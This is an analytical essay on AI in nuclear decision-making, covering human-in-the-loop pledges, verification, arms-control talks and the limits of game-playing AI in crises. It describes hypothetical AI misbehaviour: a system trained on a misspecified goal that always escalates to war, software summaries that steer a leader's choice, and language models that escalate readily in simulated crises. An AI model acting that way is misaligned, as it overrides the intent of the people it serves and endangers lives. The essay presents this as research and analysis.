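| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Joint working paper for the NPT Review Conference | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
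| United States, October 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| United States and China, November 2024 | Meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| United States, fiscal year 2025 | National Defense Authorization Act | The execution of the president's decisions on nuclear use |
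| China, November 2025 | White paper on arms control | "All relevant weapons systems", with people bearing ultimate responsibility |
| India, February 2026 | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| United States, May 2026 | National report for the NPT Review Conference | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Russia, 2026 | National report for the NPT Review Conference | The field of nuclear weapons, in which human judgement plays "a decisive role" |
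| Pakistan, undated | Reply to a United Nations resolution on military AI | Decisions to use nuclear weapons |

The broadest pledges cover "informing" a decision to use nuclear weapons as well as carrying it out. Early warning and intelligence both inform that decision, so the American, British and French wording of 2022 seems to require human control over at least some of that work. But it applies only to "critical" actions, and none of the three governments has published a list of them. Shanahan points out that their joint paper does not mention AI. The three governments presented the commitment as a continuation of long-standing policy.

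The wording of the American pledge also changed between 2022 and 2026. The Biden administration promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's report dropped the phrase about critical actions and promised one "in all cases". The new promise could be stronger, because officials can no longer exclude an action by calling it uncritical, or weaker, because one person somewhere in the process might be enough to satisfy it. The Arms Control Association treats the new wording as reaffirming the old. No new posture review has clarified it, because the Pentagon chose a less formal "nuclear strategy review".

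The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Horowitz, China and the three Western powers have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decision-making. That description goes somewhat beyond what Biden and Xi agreed, since a leader can keep control of a decision while relying heavily on AI to prepare it.

Congress's version has the force of law but is cautiously worded. It states that US policy is that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions. That principle would prevent software from sending a launch order by itself. It applies only after the president has decided, so it does not cover the advice the president received.

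Russia's position is harder to interpret. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, it called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. But it opposed including terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not define them. Pakistan used that term when it urged all nuclear-weapon states to support the principle. The seven governments may therefore share the general idea but struggle to agree on its wording.

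France's report to the 2026 review conference referred to the 2022 working paper. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint for Action, a document from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI that repeats the working paper's language about informing and executing decisions. The Blueprint adds to the political pressure to keep the promise but, like the other international statements, creates no means of enforcing it.

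Israel and North Korea probably have different reasons for not making a pledge. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and a promise about how it would decide to use them would come close to confirming it. North Korea may prefer to keep its enemies unsure what would happen if they killed its leaders. It also gains little from reassuring governments it already treats as hostile. Both explanations are inferences, and the absence of a pledge is not evidence that either state has automated its nuclear forces.

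### What a person can control and still get wrong

The US Department of Defense defined "in the loop" for weapons in 2012. A human is in the loop if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon can act by itself but an operator can stop it. These definitions are fairly clear for a drone or a missile battery, but much less clear for a chain of reports in which no single step fires a weapon.

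Suppose an opponent's submarines leave port during a crisis. Pattern-recognition software flags the departures as unusual. A language model condenses 400 reports into a one-page summary, which includes the conclusion that the opponent is probably preparing to attack. Planning software scores 30 possible responses, and the staff bring the top three to the president. An officer approves the result at each stage, and the president makes the final choice.

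This arrangement satisfies the Biden–Xi statement because a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It may also satisfy the broader pledges, since an officer approved every step. But the page might omit a report that the submarines had left for a routine exercise, and the best response might have been ranked fourth and left out. The president would choose among three options without any control over how they were selected.

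Ellsberg's threshold shows how much this could matter. If leaders would expect to lose less by striking first once the chance of being attacked exceeds 0.3, a fair reading of the 400 reports that put the chance at 0.2 would lead them to wait. A summary that left out the exercise might raise their estimate to 0.4. A person would make the decision in both cases, but the software would have changed it. (These numbers are invented, and real leaders would have other sources.)

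The Arms Control Association calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient" for this reason. Still, a state that honoured the principle could not build the automatic response that Lowther and McGiffin proposed for the United States, or a version of Perimeter without a crew. With either system, a single false alarm could lead directly to war.

Extending the pledges to everything that informs a leader would be difficult. Presidents have always relied on staff to choose what they see, and human staff can also omit an important report. A ban on all software that influences nuclear decisions would cover spreadsheets and weather forecasts. Naming particular tasks would be more practical. Governments could promise that people will compare the original satellite and radar data before anyone briefs the leader, or promise to label the parts of every summary that a language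 model wrote. Horowitz suggests discussing an agreement on human involvement in early warning, which would be a step in this direction.

### Why nobody can check

Arms control inspectors have usually checked physical objects. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. A 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25. The missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons the warheads emitted. The measurement interfered little with military operations, and experts on both sides could check it against an agreed standard.

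Inspectors have no comparable measurement to check a promise about software. They could examine the program, but its owner could install a different version after they left. Even a state with a safe system might refuse an inspection to avoid revealing how its military command works.

Even inspectors with full access to the right program might not know how it would behave in a crisis. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a neural network's internal workings to learn how it reaches its outputs, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

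Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, argue that three further differences make AI harder to negotiate over than nuclear weapons. Private companies lead the development of AI, while governments led the development of nuclear weapons. AI is digital and needs less visible infrastructure. It also changes so quickly that a treaty could be out of date before negotiators finished it. The difference in infrastructure has narrowed, because the largest AI models need enormous data centres. But a data centre reveals little about military use, since a modest computer can run a trained classifier.

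Inspectors could check people and procedures more easily than software. They could visit a warning centre to see whether separate teams receive separate data, or to watch an exercise in which someone has to reject a false alarm. A government could stage such a visit, so it would be weak proof. Cheating would still be harder, because many officers would have to keep up the pretence.

An unverified pledge can also be useful inside the country that makes it. An American officer who receives a proposal to automate a launch order can cite the law, and Congress can ask commanders whether they comply. This works best where legislators and journalists are free to ask such questions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit, which seems reasonable for governments that face little scrutiny at home.

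### Talks and smaller steps

As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to implement or enforce the human-in-the-loop principle. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. They could use it to define the decision that Biden and Xi had agreed to keep under human control, but it might equally focus on commercial models or terrorism and leave out nuclear command.

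Past talks show how easily nuclear commitments can be dropped. Shanahan notes that an early American draft of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions. The final version, which about 60 countries have endorsed, does not mention nuclear weapons. The broader text may have attracted more signatures, but it omits the most dangerous use of the technology.

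The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an international expert group, has proposed legally binding limits on AI in nuclear command. Horowitz thinks less formal confidence-building measures are more realistic for now. He proposes an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Countries would tell one another about the AI-enabled systems they deploy and could explain an accident before the other side treated it as an attack.

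Such an agreement would help most with incidents such as a drone straying across a border, and less with an error inside a warning centre, which a government might never admit. It would also work better in peacetime than in a crisis, when a rival might dismiss a report of a software malfunction as a lie. Horowitz acknowledges that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is.

Governments could also share safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. Horowitz suggests looking for an equivalent that makes AI safer without making it more capable, but says it is unclear how this could work technically. For instance, a method for testing whether a warning classifier recognises unfamiliar signals would make false alarms less likely, but it would also help its owner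 build a better classifier.

### Do secure states take fewer risks?

Horowitz's main prediction is that states that are confident in their second-strike capability will be less likely to use AI in dangerous ways in their nuclear forces. Such a state can wait before responding to an attack, so it gains little from speed or automatic retaliation and has little reason to accept a greater risk of accidents. He therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does.

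He offers some supporting cases. Senior American officials have been unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear tasks, and the United States decided to keep a crew in its B-21 bomber. Russia, whose conventional forces are weaker, has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Britain, which has submarines that are very hard to find, also fits. In 2022 it promised to keep human control and urged other nuclear-armed states to do the same.

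Other cases fit the prediction less well. Russia, for example, has many mobile launchers and submarines as well as silos, so its second strike is secure by most outside estimates. Horowitz can reply that the prediction depends on how secure Russian leaders feel, and the Soviet leaders who built Perimeter apparently did not trust their missiles to survive. But if the only evidence that a state feels insecure is that it takes risks with automation, no case could disprove the prediction. A fair test would need separate evidence of confidence, such as how many submarines a state keeps at sea or whether it plans to launch on warning.

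Horowitz names Pakistan as a state that might be tempted, and expects insecure states to be less willing to accept limits. Yet Pakistan has endorsed the 2024 blueprint and called on all nuclear-weapon states to support human control, while the final Political Declaration, an American initiative, left nuclear weapons out. These statements commit Pakistan to little, and it may hope to restrain richer rivals that are ahead in AI. Its support for the principle still counts slightly against Horowitz's prediction.

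How much AI a state uses also does not determine how dangerous those uses are. The United States probably has one of the most secure second strikes, and Cotton and Davis both spoke of using AI more widely. This contradicts Horowitz only if those uses are dangerous. A state with a secure second strike may even be able to use more AI in some roles, such as dismissing doubtful alarms, because it can survive the mistakes.

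With only nine nuclear-armed states, the pattern would have to be almost perfect to be convincing. Suppose four of the nine lack confidence in their second strike and three of the nine adopt risky forms of automation. If confidence made no difference, there would be about a 5% chance that all three came from those four and about a 40% chance that at least two did, so a single exception would leave very little evidence for the prediction. These numbers are also invented, because nobody has a reliable list of which states have adopted which forms of automation.

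The type of government could produce a similar pattern. Autocrats who distrust their officers might want algorithms whether or not they feared a foreign attack, and several of the states that seem most likely to automate are autocracies. China's choices may eventually help show which explanation is better. Davis expects China to have at least 1,000 operational warheads by the end of the decade and says its new missile fields will make its forces more survivable. If China becomes more cautious about automation as its forces become more secure, that would support Horowitz's explanation. If it automates more, distrust of officers would look like the better explanation.

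Confidence can also be low in states with large arsenals. Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their forces to close what they see as gaps in their deterrents. Some of those gaps are in smaller nuclear weapons for regional wars and have little to do with whether a state could retaliate after a massive attack. A government could be sure that its submarines could retaliate and still worry that an opponent would not believe its threats in a limited war. Horowitz's prediction covers worries about retaliation much better than worries about limited war.

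One state's choice of nuclear targets might affect how another uses AI. Elbridge Colby, who leads the Pentagon's review of nuclear strategy, wants to put less emphasis on destroying an opponent's nuclear forces, according to an NBC News report that the Arms Control Association cites. That could give Russia and China somewhat less reason to fear a disarming strike and therefore to automate their response. But they would have to believe the change was real, and the United States would still have the accurate missiles that worry them. According to the same report, the Pentagon also wants more credible options for using nuclear weapons in regional wars, which could give Russia and China a new reason to act quickly.

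## Why games with fixed rules differ from nuclear crises

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. These victories made some strategists wonder whether AI could also outplay people in war, and perhaps in a nuclear crisis. The answer depends on how much of AlphaGo's success came from features of Go that a crisis lacks.

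### What strategists took from AlphaGo

Geist and Lohn (2018) wrote that Go is far simpler than nuclear war because players take turns and every move is clearly defined, although AlphaGo had astonished even experts. Their report, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, reported on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 with participants from nuclear security, AI research and government. They thought AI might play parts of military wargames better than people by 2040. Commanders would then probably consider its advice at least as good as a human adviser's, but Geist and Lohn warned that this trust might not be justified.

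The American Go E-Journal's *Go Spotting* (2019) attributes the remark about astonishment to the workshops, but in the report it is Geist and Lohn's own comment. The workshop participants disagreed about whether people would let a computer influence decisions on nuclear war, and those who could imagine it tended to be younger.

Chinese officers seem to have taken AlphaGo more seriously. In *AlphaGo and Beyond*, Kania (2017) writes that Lee's defeat led to high-level seminars in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which usually draws its lessons from other countries' wars. A Chinese commentary quoted in Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) claims that "Go and warfare are quite similar", comparing the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. In 2019 The Economist reported that a workshop at China's Academy of Military Science had concluded that AI could devise better stratagems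 than a human player. That wording comes from Kania's summary, in China Brief's *Learning Without Fighting*, of the lessons that Chinese strategists drew from AlphaGo, and is not a quotation from the workshop.

The PLA has not fought a war since 1979, which gives it a particular reason to be interested in games. It also worries about speed. PLA Daily (2021), the armed forces' newspaper, claimed that the cycle from observing a target to acting on it had shrunk from about three days in the Gulf War of 1991 to ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and argued that decisions based only on a commander's experience had become too slow. Such decisions may be too slow for hitting a moving target, but a government in a nuclear crisis may do better by waiting.

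Other Chinese writers were more cautious. Zhu (2017), who directs a strategic studies centre at China's National University of Defense Technology, wrote *AI and the next revolution in military defense* just after Ke's defeat. Zhu argued that AI might never replace human ingenuity and that an enemy could corrupt it with malware.

Chinese researchers soon moved from Go to wargames. In September 2017, a system called Prophet 1.0 beat human teams by seven games to one, according to China Brief. If the two sides had been equally good, Prophet would have had only about a 3.5% chance of winning at least seven of the eight games. The result is fairly good evidence that Prophet was better at that wargame, but it doesn't show that the wargame resembled a war. Kania expected the move from games to real battlefields to be difficult.

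American officials have also misused Go as a guide to how China thinks. At an army symposium in 2019, several speakers explained Chinese strategy by saying that China plays Go. C4ISRNET objected that a 1969 book had made the same kind of argument about Vietnam, and that better Go programs had brought no strategic insight.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues described in the journal *Science* in 2018, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without any. It works as follows:

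1. Programmers supply the rules. The program can then list every legal move in a position and calculate exactly what position each move leads to.
2. A neural network evaluates the position. It gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing, and it predicts the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. At first these outputs are close to random.
3. The program searches ahead. It follows hundreds of possible lines of play, asks the network to evaluate the position at the end of each, and uses the answers to decide which lines to examine next.
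4. The program plays a move, favouring those it examined most often, and then does the same for the other side. When the game ends, the rules say who won.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its predictions come closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities come closer to the choices made after searching. The program then plays more games with the improved network.

At each point in the search, the program follows the move with the highest value of

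Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to so far, and P is the probability the network gave the move. N is the number of times the program has examined any move from this position, n is the number of times it has examined this move, and c sets how much the program explores.

In an invented example where c is 1, the network assigns move A a probability of 0.6 and move B only 0.1. After the program has examined A 30 times and B nine times, A's average evaluation is 0.1 and B's is 0.3. The formula gives A about 0.22 and B about 0.36, so the program examines B next. AlphaZero can therefore find a strong move even when its network initially assigned that move a low probability.

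AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in about nine hours. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest.

AlphaZero can learn chess and Go by playing only against itself because both games are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. Such games have a strategy that guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent. AlphaZero only approximates this strategy, but the closer it comes, the less it matters who the opponent is or what they are thinking.

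### 27 October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-documented nuclear crisis, and 27 October was probably its most dangerous day. Twelve days earlier, American analysts had identified Soviet nuclear missiles under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy demanded their removal and ordered the navy to stop further deliveries.

On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested in a private letter that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning Moscow radio broadcast a second message, which also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers could not tell whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or whether colleagues had overruled him.

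Around midday, a Soviet air-defence unit shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers on the island gave the order without Moscow's approval. Kennedy's advisers had earlier agreed that the United States would respond to such an attack by bombing the site that fired the missile, but Kennedy decided to wait. The same day, another U-2 flying near the North Pole strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigation error, and Soviet fighters tried to intercept it.

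In the Atlantic, American ships were dropping practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The United States had told Moscow what this signal meant, but the crew apparently never received the explanation. B-59 was hot, low on battery power and out of contact with Moscow. The Americans did not know that it also carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and that Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm him. Crew members' accounts differ on when this happened and how close Savitsky came to firing.

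That evening the president's brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and told him that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months, but only if the Soviet Union kept the arrangement secret. Only a few of the president's advisers knew about the offer. The next morning Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

### What Go supplies and a crisis does not

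Both players in Go see the whole board. In 1962 American leaders did not know about the nuclear torpedo on the Soviet submarine B-59, or that Soviet forces in Cuba had dozens of nuclear warheads for short-range weapons that they could use against an invasion. A program comparing an invasion with a blockade would have missed the main danger of invading unless someone had included the possibility of these warheads in its inputs. Searching through more moves would not have helped, because every sequence would have started from an incorrect description of the Soviet forces.

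A Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone, but nobody could have listed everything Kennedy might do during the Cuban missile crisis. His offer to remove American missiles from Turkey combined a concession, a timetable and a promise of secrecy, and changing any one of them would have made it a different move. A language model could have suggested such an offer, but AlphaZero could not. Someone would still have had to predict how Khrushchev would react, how Turkey and the other NATO allies would react if they found out, and whether Dobrynin would report the offer accurately.

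The aims were not fixed either. Khrushchev's demands changed overnight, and Kennedy had to weigh Soviet missiles in Cuba against the risk of war, the confidence of America's allies and his position at home. Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expects this to be a general problem for AI in national strategy, because the data and goals are more ambiguous than in battlefield tasks.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned about badly chosen goals in 1960. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* discussed a draughts program by Arthur Samuel that had learned to beat its author. Wiener thought governments might use similar machines to decide when to fire nuclear weapons, and that the machines would have to learn from wargames. If the rules for winning the game did not match what a country wanted, he argued, the machine might achieve "a nominal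 victory on points" while destroying everything the country cared about.

A small invented example shows how this could happen. Two governments must each hold firm or back down:

| | Opponent holds firm | Opponent backs down |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold firm** | War: both lose 100 | We gain 5, they lose 5 |
| **We back down** | We lose 5, they gain 5 | Neither gains nor loses |

A government that expects its opponent to hold firm should back down, because it would lose 5 by backing down and 100 in a war. But suppose that programmers who are used to Go train a system to maximise its lead over the opponent. War then counts as a draw, because both sides lose the same amount. If the opponent holds firm or backs down, holding firm gives a lead of 0 or 10 respectively, while backing down gives −10 or 0. The system would therefore always hold firm, and two such systems would always go to war.

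Better programming can remove this mistake, but it cannot make self-play as reliable as it is in Go. When both sides want to avoid disaster, the best move depends on what the other side expects. A system that has played only against itself may learn to signal restraint in a way that no foreign government recognises. The practice depth charges were a signal of this kind. Their meaning was clear to the sailors who dropped them, but apparently not to the crew of B-59.

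In *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who studied conflict, distinguished three kinds of conflict. In a fight each side tries to harm the other, in a game each tries to outwit the other, and in a debate each tries to change the other's mind. Robert Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin had elements of all three. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), Rapoport objected that nuclear strategists assigned numbers to outcomes such as the loss of cities and then treated their calculations as neutral, although they had made most of the moral judgement in choosing the numbers. This criticism applies equally to the invented numbers above, which can show that a goal is dangerous but not how bad a war would be.

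Go also has a single player on each side, whereas Payne points out that the people in immediate control of nuclear weapons may not reflect their leaders' intentions. The loss of Anderson's U-2 shows how misleading it can be to ignore this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the shooting an American analyst saw a 20% chance that Moscow had decided to escalate, and a 50% chance that it would shoot down a U-2 if it had. If the analyst thought there was only a 1% chance that Soviet units would fire without orders from Moscow, the shooting would raise the estimate that Moscow was escalating to about 93%. If the analyst thought there was a 20% chance that local officers would fire on their own, the same shooting would raise the estimate to only about 38%.

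### No nuclear wars to learn from

AlphaZero learned from 44 million chess games, each with a clear result. No two states have ever fought a nuclear war against each other. If nuclear-armed states had gone through 20 serious crises without a nuclear war, the true risk of one in each crisis could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That figure assumes that the crises were similar and independent, which real crises have not been.

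It is also hard to tell which moves in a crisis worked. Some historians think that Khrushchev had already decided to withdraw before he learned of the private offer. If so, a system trained to copy the offer because the crisis ended well would learn the wrong lesson. AlphaZero faces a similar problem in chess, where one game does not show which of 40 moves won it, but it can identify the useful moves by playing millions of games.

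Designers can simulate any number of crises, but the simulations contain only what they thought to include, as with the simulated attacks used to train launch detectors. If simulated submarine crews always received their messages, the training would give a system no evidence that dropping practice depth charges could be dangerous.

Geist and Lohn fairly point out that the lack of nuclear wars also limits what people can learn. Nobody in the White House in 1962 had managed a crisis of this kind before. Payne says AI might do better than people in some ways, since it would not be subject to groupthink or bureaucratic politics. But he also thinks Kennedy's behaviour had little to do with the abstract rationality that some theorists recommended. Rendall and colleagues cite his argument that AI built on such theories might have made mistakes in 1962 that the officials avoided, though nobody can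 rerun the crisis to check. The lack of data is therefore a reason to distrust any claim that a person or a machine has mastered nuclear crises.

### Harder games

Since AlphaGo, researchers have built systems for games that are less orderly than Go. Each of the following brings back some difficulty of a real crisis:

| Game | System | Result against people | Difficulty it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
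| Two-player no-limit poker | Libratus, 2017 | Beat four professionals over 120,000 hands | Hidden cards and bluffing |
| Stratego | DeepNash, 2022 | Won 84% of its games against expert players online | Much more hidden information, over a much longer game |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar, 2019 | Ranked above 99.8% of active players | Many units to command at once, in real time, with much of the map hidden |
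| Diplomacy | Cicero, 2022 | In the top 10% of players with more than one game | Negotiation among seven players whose interests partly overlap |

Poker shows how a machine can cope with hidden information. A player who bets only on good cards reveals them by betting, so a good program has to bluff at the right rate. Suppose the pot holds 100 and a player bets 100 more. The opponent must pay 100 for a chance to win 200, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. The opponent should always call if the player bluffs more often than that, and always fold if the player bluffs less often. The poker program Libratus worked out such rates for a vast number of situations.

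A poker player who holds two cards from a deck of 52 can list all 1,225 pairs that the opponent might hold. In 1962 nobody in Washington had a complete list of the weapons that might be on a Soviet submarine. A poker player can also estimate an opponent's bluffing rate over thousands of hands, while leaders have very few chances to learn how often a rival's nuclear threats are bluffs.

Stratego is closer to a nuclear crisis than chess is, because players hide information from each other. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which can be done in about 10^33 ways, and a piece usually reveals its rank only when it fights. DeepNash learned to play at an expert level without the look-ahead search that AlphaZero uses. But both players still start with the same pieces and know how many of each there are.

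In StarCraft II, players build an economy and an army while scouting for the enemy. A program that trains only against itself can go round in circles, with each new strategy beating the last one but losing to an older one, as in rock, paper, scissors. AlphaStar's developers therefore started from recordings of human games and trained it against a league of opponents, some of which existed only to find its weaknesses. The game is closer to military planning than Go is, but the players are still trying to destroy each other, and a defeated player can start another game.

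The board game Diplomacy comes closest to the meeting between Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, promise to support one another and then reveal their moves at the same time. Cicero, Meta's system for playing Diplomacy, used a language model to write messages and a planning system to predict what the other players would do. Meta trained it on tens of thousands of human games because a system that learned only by playing itself might have developed habits that people would not understand or trust.

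An AI can train on tens of thousands of games of the board game Diplomacy, but nobody has that many nuclear crises to train one on. A single player also controls everything a power does in Diplomacy, whereas in a real crisis a local officer can shoot down an aircraft against the leadership's wishes. And a player who betrays an ally can join a new game the next day, which a government can't do.

Professional wargames add other difficulties. *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares them with Go, poker and StarCraft, and stresses that the two sides differ, chance plays a realistic part and single decisions carry high risks. A good wargame could combine most of the features in the table, but someone would still have to decide what the players may do and how the other side's leaders respond to being frightened. Experts on nuclear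 crises disagree most about these two points.

### When players have to discover the rules

All of the systems in the table played games whose rules people had written down. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, however, learned to predict how chess, Go and various video games would unfold without being told how the moves worked, though it needed a great deal of practice. The fact that nobody can supply the rules of a crisis in advance is therefore no longer enough to show that AI would be useless in one.

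ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether AI can quickly work out a game's rules and goal without instructions. Players have to try actions and watch what changes on the screen. According to the foundation, people can solve all of the games. The best AI system scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026.

By September the position had changed. "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but either is enough to show that AI can work out unfamiliar rules from a limited number of observations.

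The ability to form several theories about an opponent and suggest an observation that would distinguish between them is more relevant to a crisis than AlphaGo's victory was. An adviser with this ability could be very useful. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, it might have asked how a Soviet submarine out of contact with Moscow would learn what the US Navy's depth charges meant.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have rules that stay the same while the player is learning them. In a nuclear crisis, an opponent that realises a machine is studying it can change its behaviour or stage a misleading pattern. Every game is also designed to have a solution, and players can see whether an action had any effect. In a crisis, however, a government may never learn whether its warning frightened the other side or only annoyed it.

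Players of ARC-AGI-3 can also make mistakes safely. Unnecessary actions lower their score, but they can restart a level if they fail. To find out whether the Soviet Union would retaliate for an air strike on Cuba, the United States would have had to bomb Cuba. Governments can run some safer experiments, and the meeting with Dobrynin was partly one. An AI system would have to judge in advance which experiments are safe, because it could not learn this from fatal mistakes.

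### Where games are useful

Some security problems resemble games with fixed rules. *The Importance of History in Technology and Security Policy Analysis* (Elkus, 2015) describes a system that used game theory to schedule police patrols on public transport in Los Angeles. Its main advantage was randomness. People are bad at acting randomly, so fare dodgers can learn a human scheduler's habits.

A navy watching two straits has a similar problem. Suppose that a single patrol aircraft has a 90% chance of detecting a submarine in a narrow strait and a 60% chance in a wide one, but can watch only one strait a day. If it always watches the narrow strait, the submarine will use the wide one. If it chooses the narrow strait at random on 40% of days and the wide one on 60%, it has a 36% chance of detecting the submarine whichever route the submarine takes. No other schedule guarantees more. (The detection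 rates are invented.)

This works because the two sides in the search have opposing aims, the choices are few, and the navy can measure how well its sensors perform and try again the next day. The game leaves out whether the navy should want to find the submarine at all, since a rival that fears for its missile submarines is more dangerous in a crisis. Someone has to consider that before asking the computer for a schedule.

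Games also helped Cold War researchers think about crises they could not study directly. Elkus notes that much of what they then believed about real confrontations was faulty or completely wrong, so history was not a safe substitute. He describes Schelling as combining history and psychology with mathematical thought experiments. Schelling's models of surprise attack show that fear can reinforce itself and that secure weapons weaken this effect. The models do not predict when a war will start, but they are still useful because a model can show that a new weapon gives both sides more reason to strike first, even if nobody knows any of the model's numerical values.

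*Games and Simulation* defends the use of the word "game". It accepts that the word may trivialise war, but suggests that some distance from the horror helps people think about how to prevent war, provided they sometimes remember what the word stands for. Rapoport would probably have replied that strategists do not remember this often enough. Both views seem right, because writing an outcome as a payoff of −100 makes it easier to compare two policies but also easier to forget what the number means.

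### Can strategic skill defeat deterrence?

Even if AI eventually overcomes these difficulties and becomes much better than any government at strategy, it might still be unable to win a nuclear confrontation the way AlphaZero wins at chess. A chess player who is outplayed can no longer do any harm, but a state that is outplayed in a crisis may still have a submarine at sea, which can destroy the same number of cities however badly the government has negotiated.

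If leaders consider the loss of several cities 1,000 times as important as anything they could gain, an attack is worthwhile for them only if the chance of retaliation is below 0.1%. Strategic skill could lower that chance by helping them find and destroy the opponent's submarine, cut it off from its orders, or convince the opponent's leaders that retaliation would be pointless. Finding and destroying the submarine also requires sensors and weapons. The other two methods leave the submarine able to fire, so they work only if they control what people decide to do.

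A British submarine commander with a letter of last resort has to judge whether the country still exists, and an attacker might influence this judgement with fake radio broadcasts. But a crew that receives few messages gives an attacker few opportunities to manipulate it. The attacker would have to deceive every surviving crew, and would not know how a particular commander would react to silence, contradictory reports or a suspicion of being tricked.

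Skill could matter more in a struggle that stops short of all-out attack. Payne contrasts two Cold War views. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, thought a state could win by threatening to escalate further than its opponent dared, perhaps even after nuclear weapons had been used. The political scientist Robert Jervis thought nobody could know beforehand whether a limited war would stay limited, because the losing side could still destroy the winner. A better strategist could gain a great deal if Kahn was right, but would face much the same risk as everyone else if Jervis was, partly because leaders do not yet know what they themselves will do.

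Some Chinese military writing is optimistic about controlling war. PLA Daily suggested in 2019 that superior calculation might allow a country to win without fighting, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*. An authoritative Chinese text of 2013 describes "war control" as the ability to adjust a war's intensity and scope precisely. The events of 27 October 1962 are strong evidence against relying on such control. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid nuclear war, but neither could control the U-2s, the air-defence unit in Cuba or the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59. A better strategist in the White House could have planned for more of these accidents but could not have given orders to Savitsky, the submarine's captain.

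Better strategic advice could also help a state gain power over its rival in steps too small to provoke a nuclear response. The rival could respond by setting firmer red lines or taking more risks, and the advice would then have to account for this change from its past behavior.

Scholars disagree about how far these limits would hold against a superintelligence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to disarm an opponent. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and compare people speculating about this to gorillas wondering how human beings might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive, but it does not identify any way to stop a hidden submarine. A superintelligence would still need some physical or human means of doing that.

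Leaders would also have to trust the plan. Suppose a strategic AI estimates the chance of retaliation at 0.01%, and an attack would be worthwhile only if the chance were below 0.1%. If leaders think there is a 1% chance that the system is wrong and retaliation is certain, the overall chance of retaliation is about 1%, ten times that limit. Victories in wargames could not reduce the chance of error by much, because they would not show whether the system's model of the opponent was accurate. But they might persuade leaders to ignore the possibility of error, which is the kind of misplaced trust that Geist and Lohn feared.

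## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Unlike AlphaZero, which needs explicit rules, a language model can take part in any crisis that can be described in words. Researchers can run a model through the same simulated crisis hundreds of times and count how often it escalates. Since 2024, several studies have found that models escalate readily, but the rates vary widely between studies, and researchers disagree about why.

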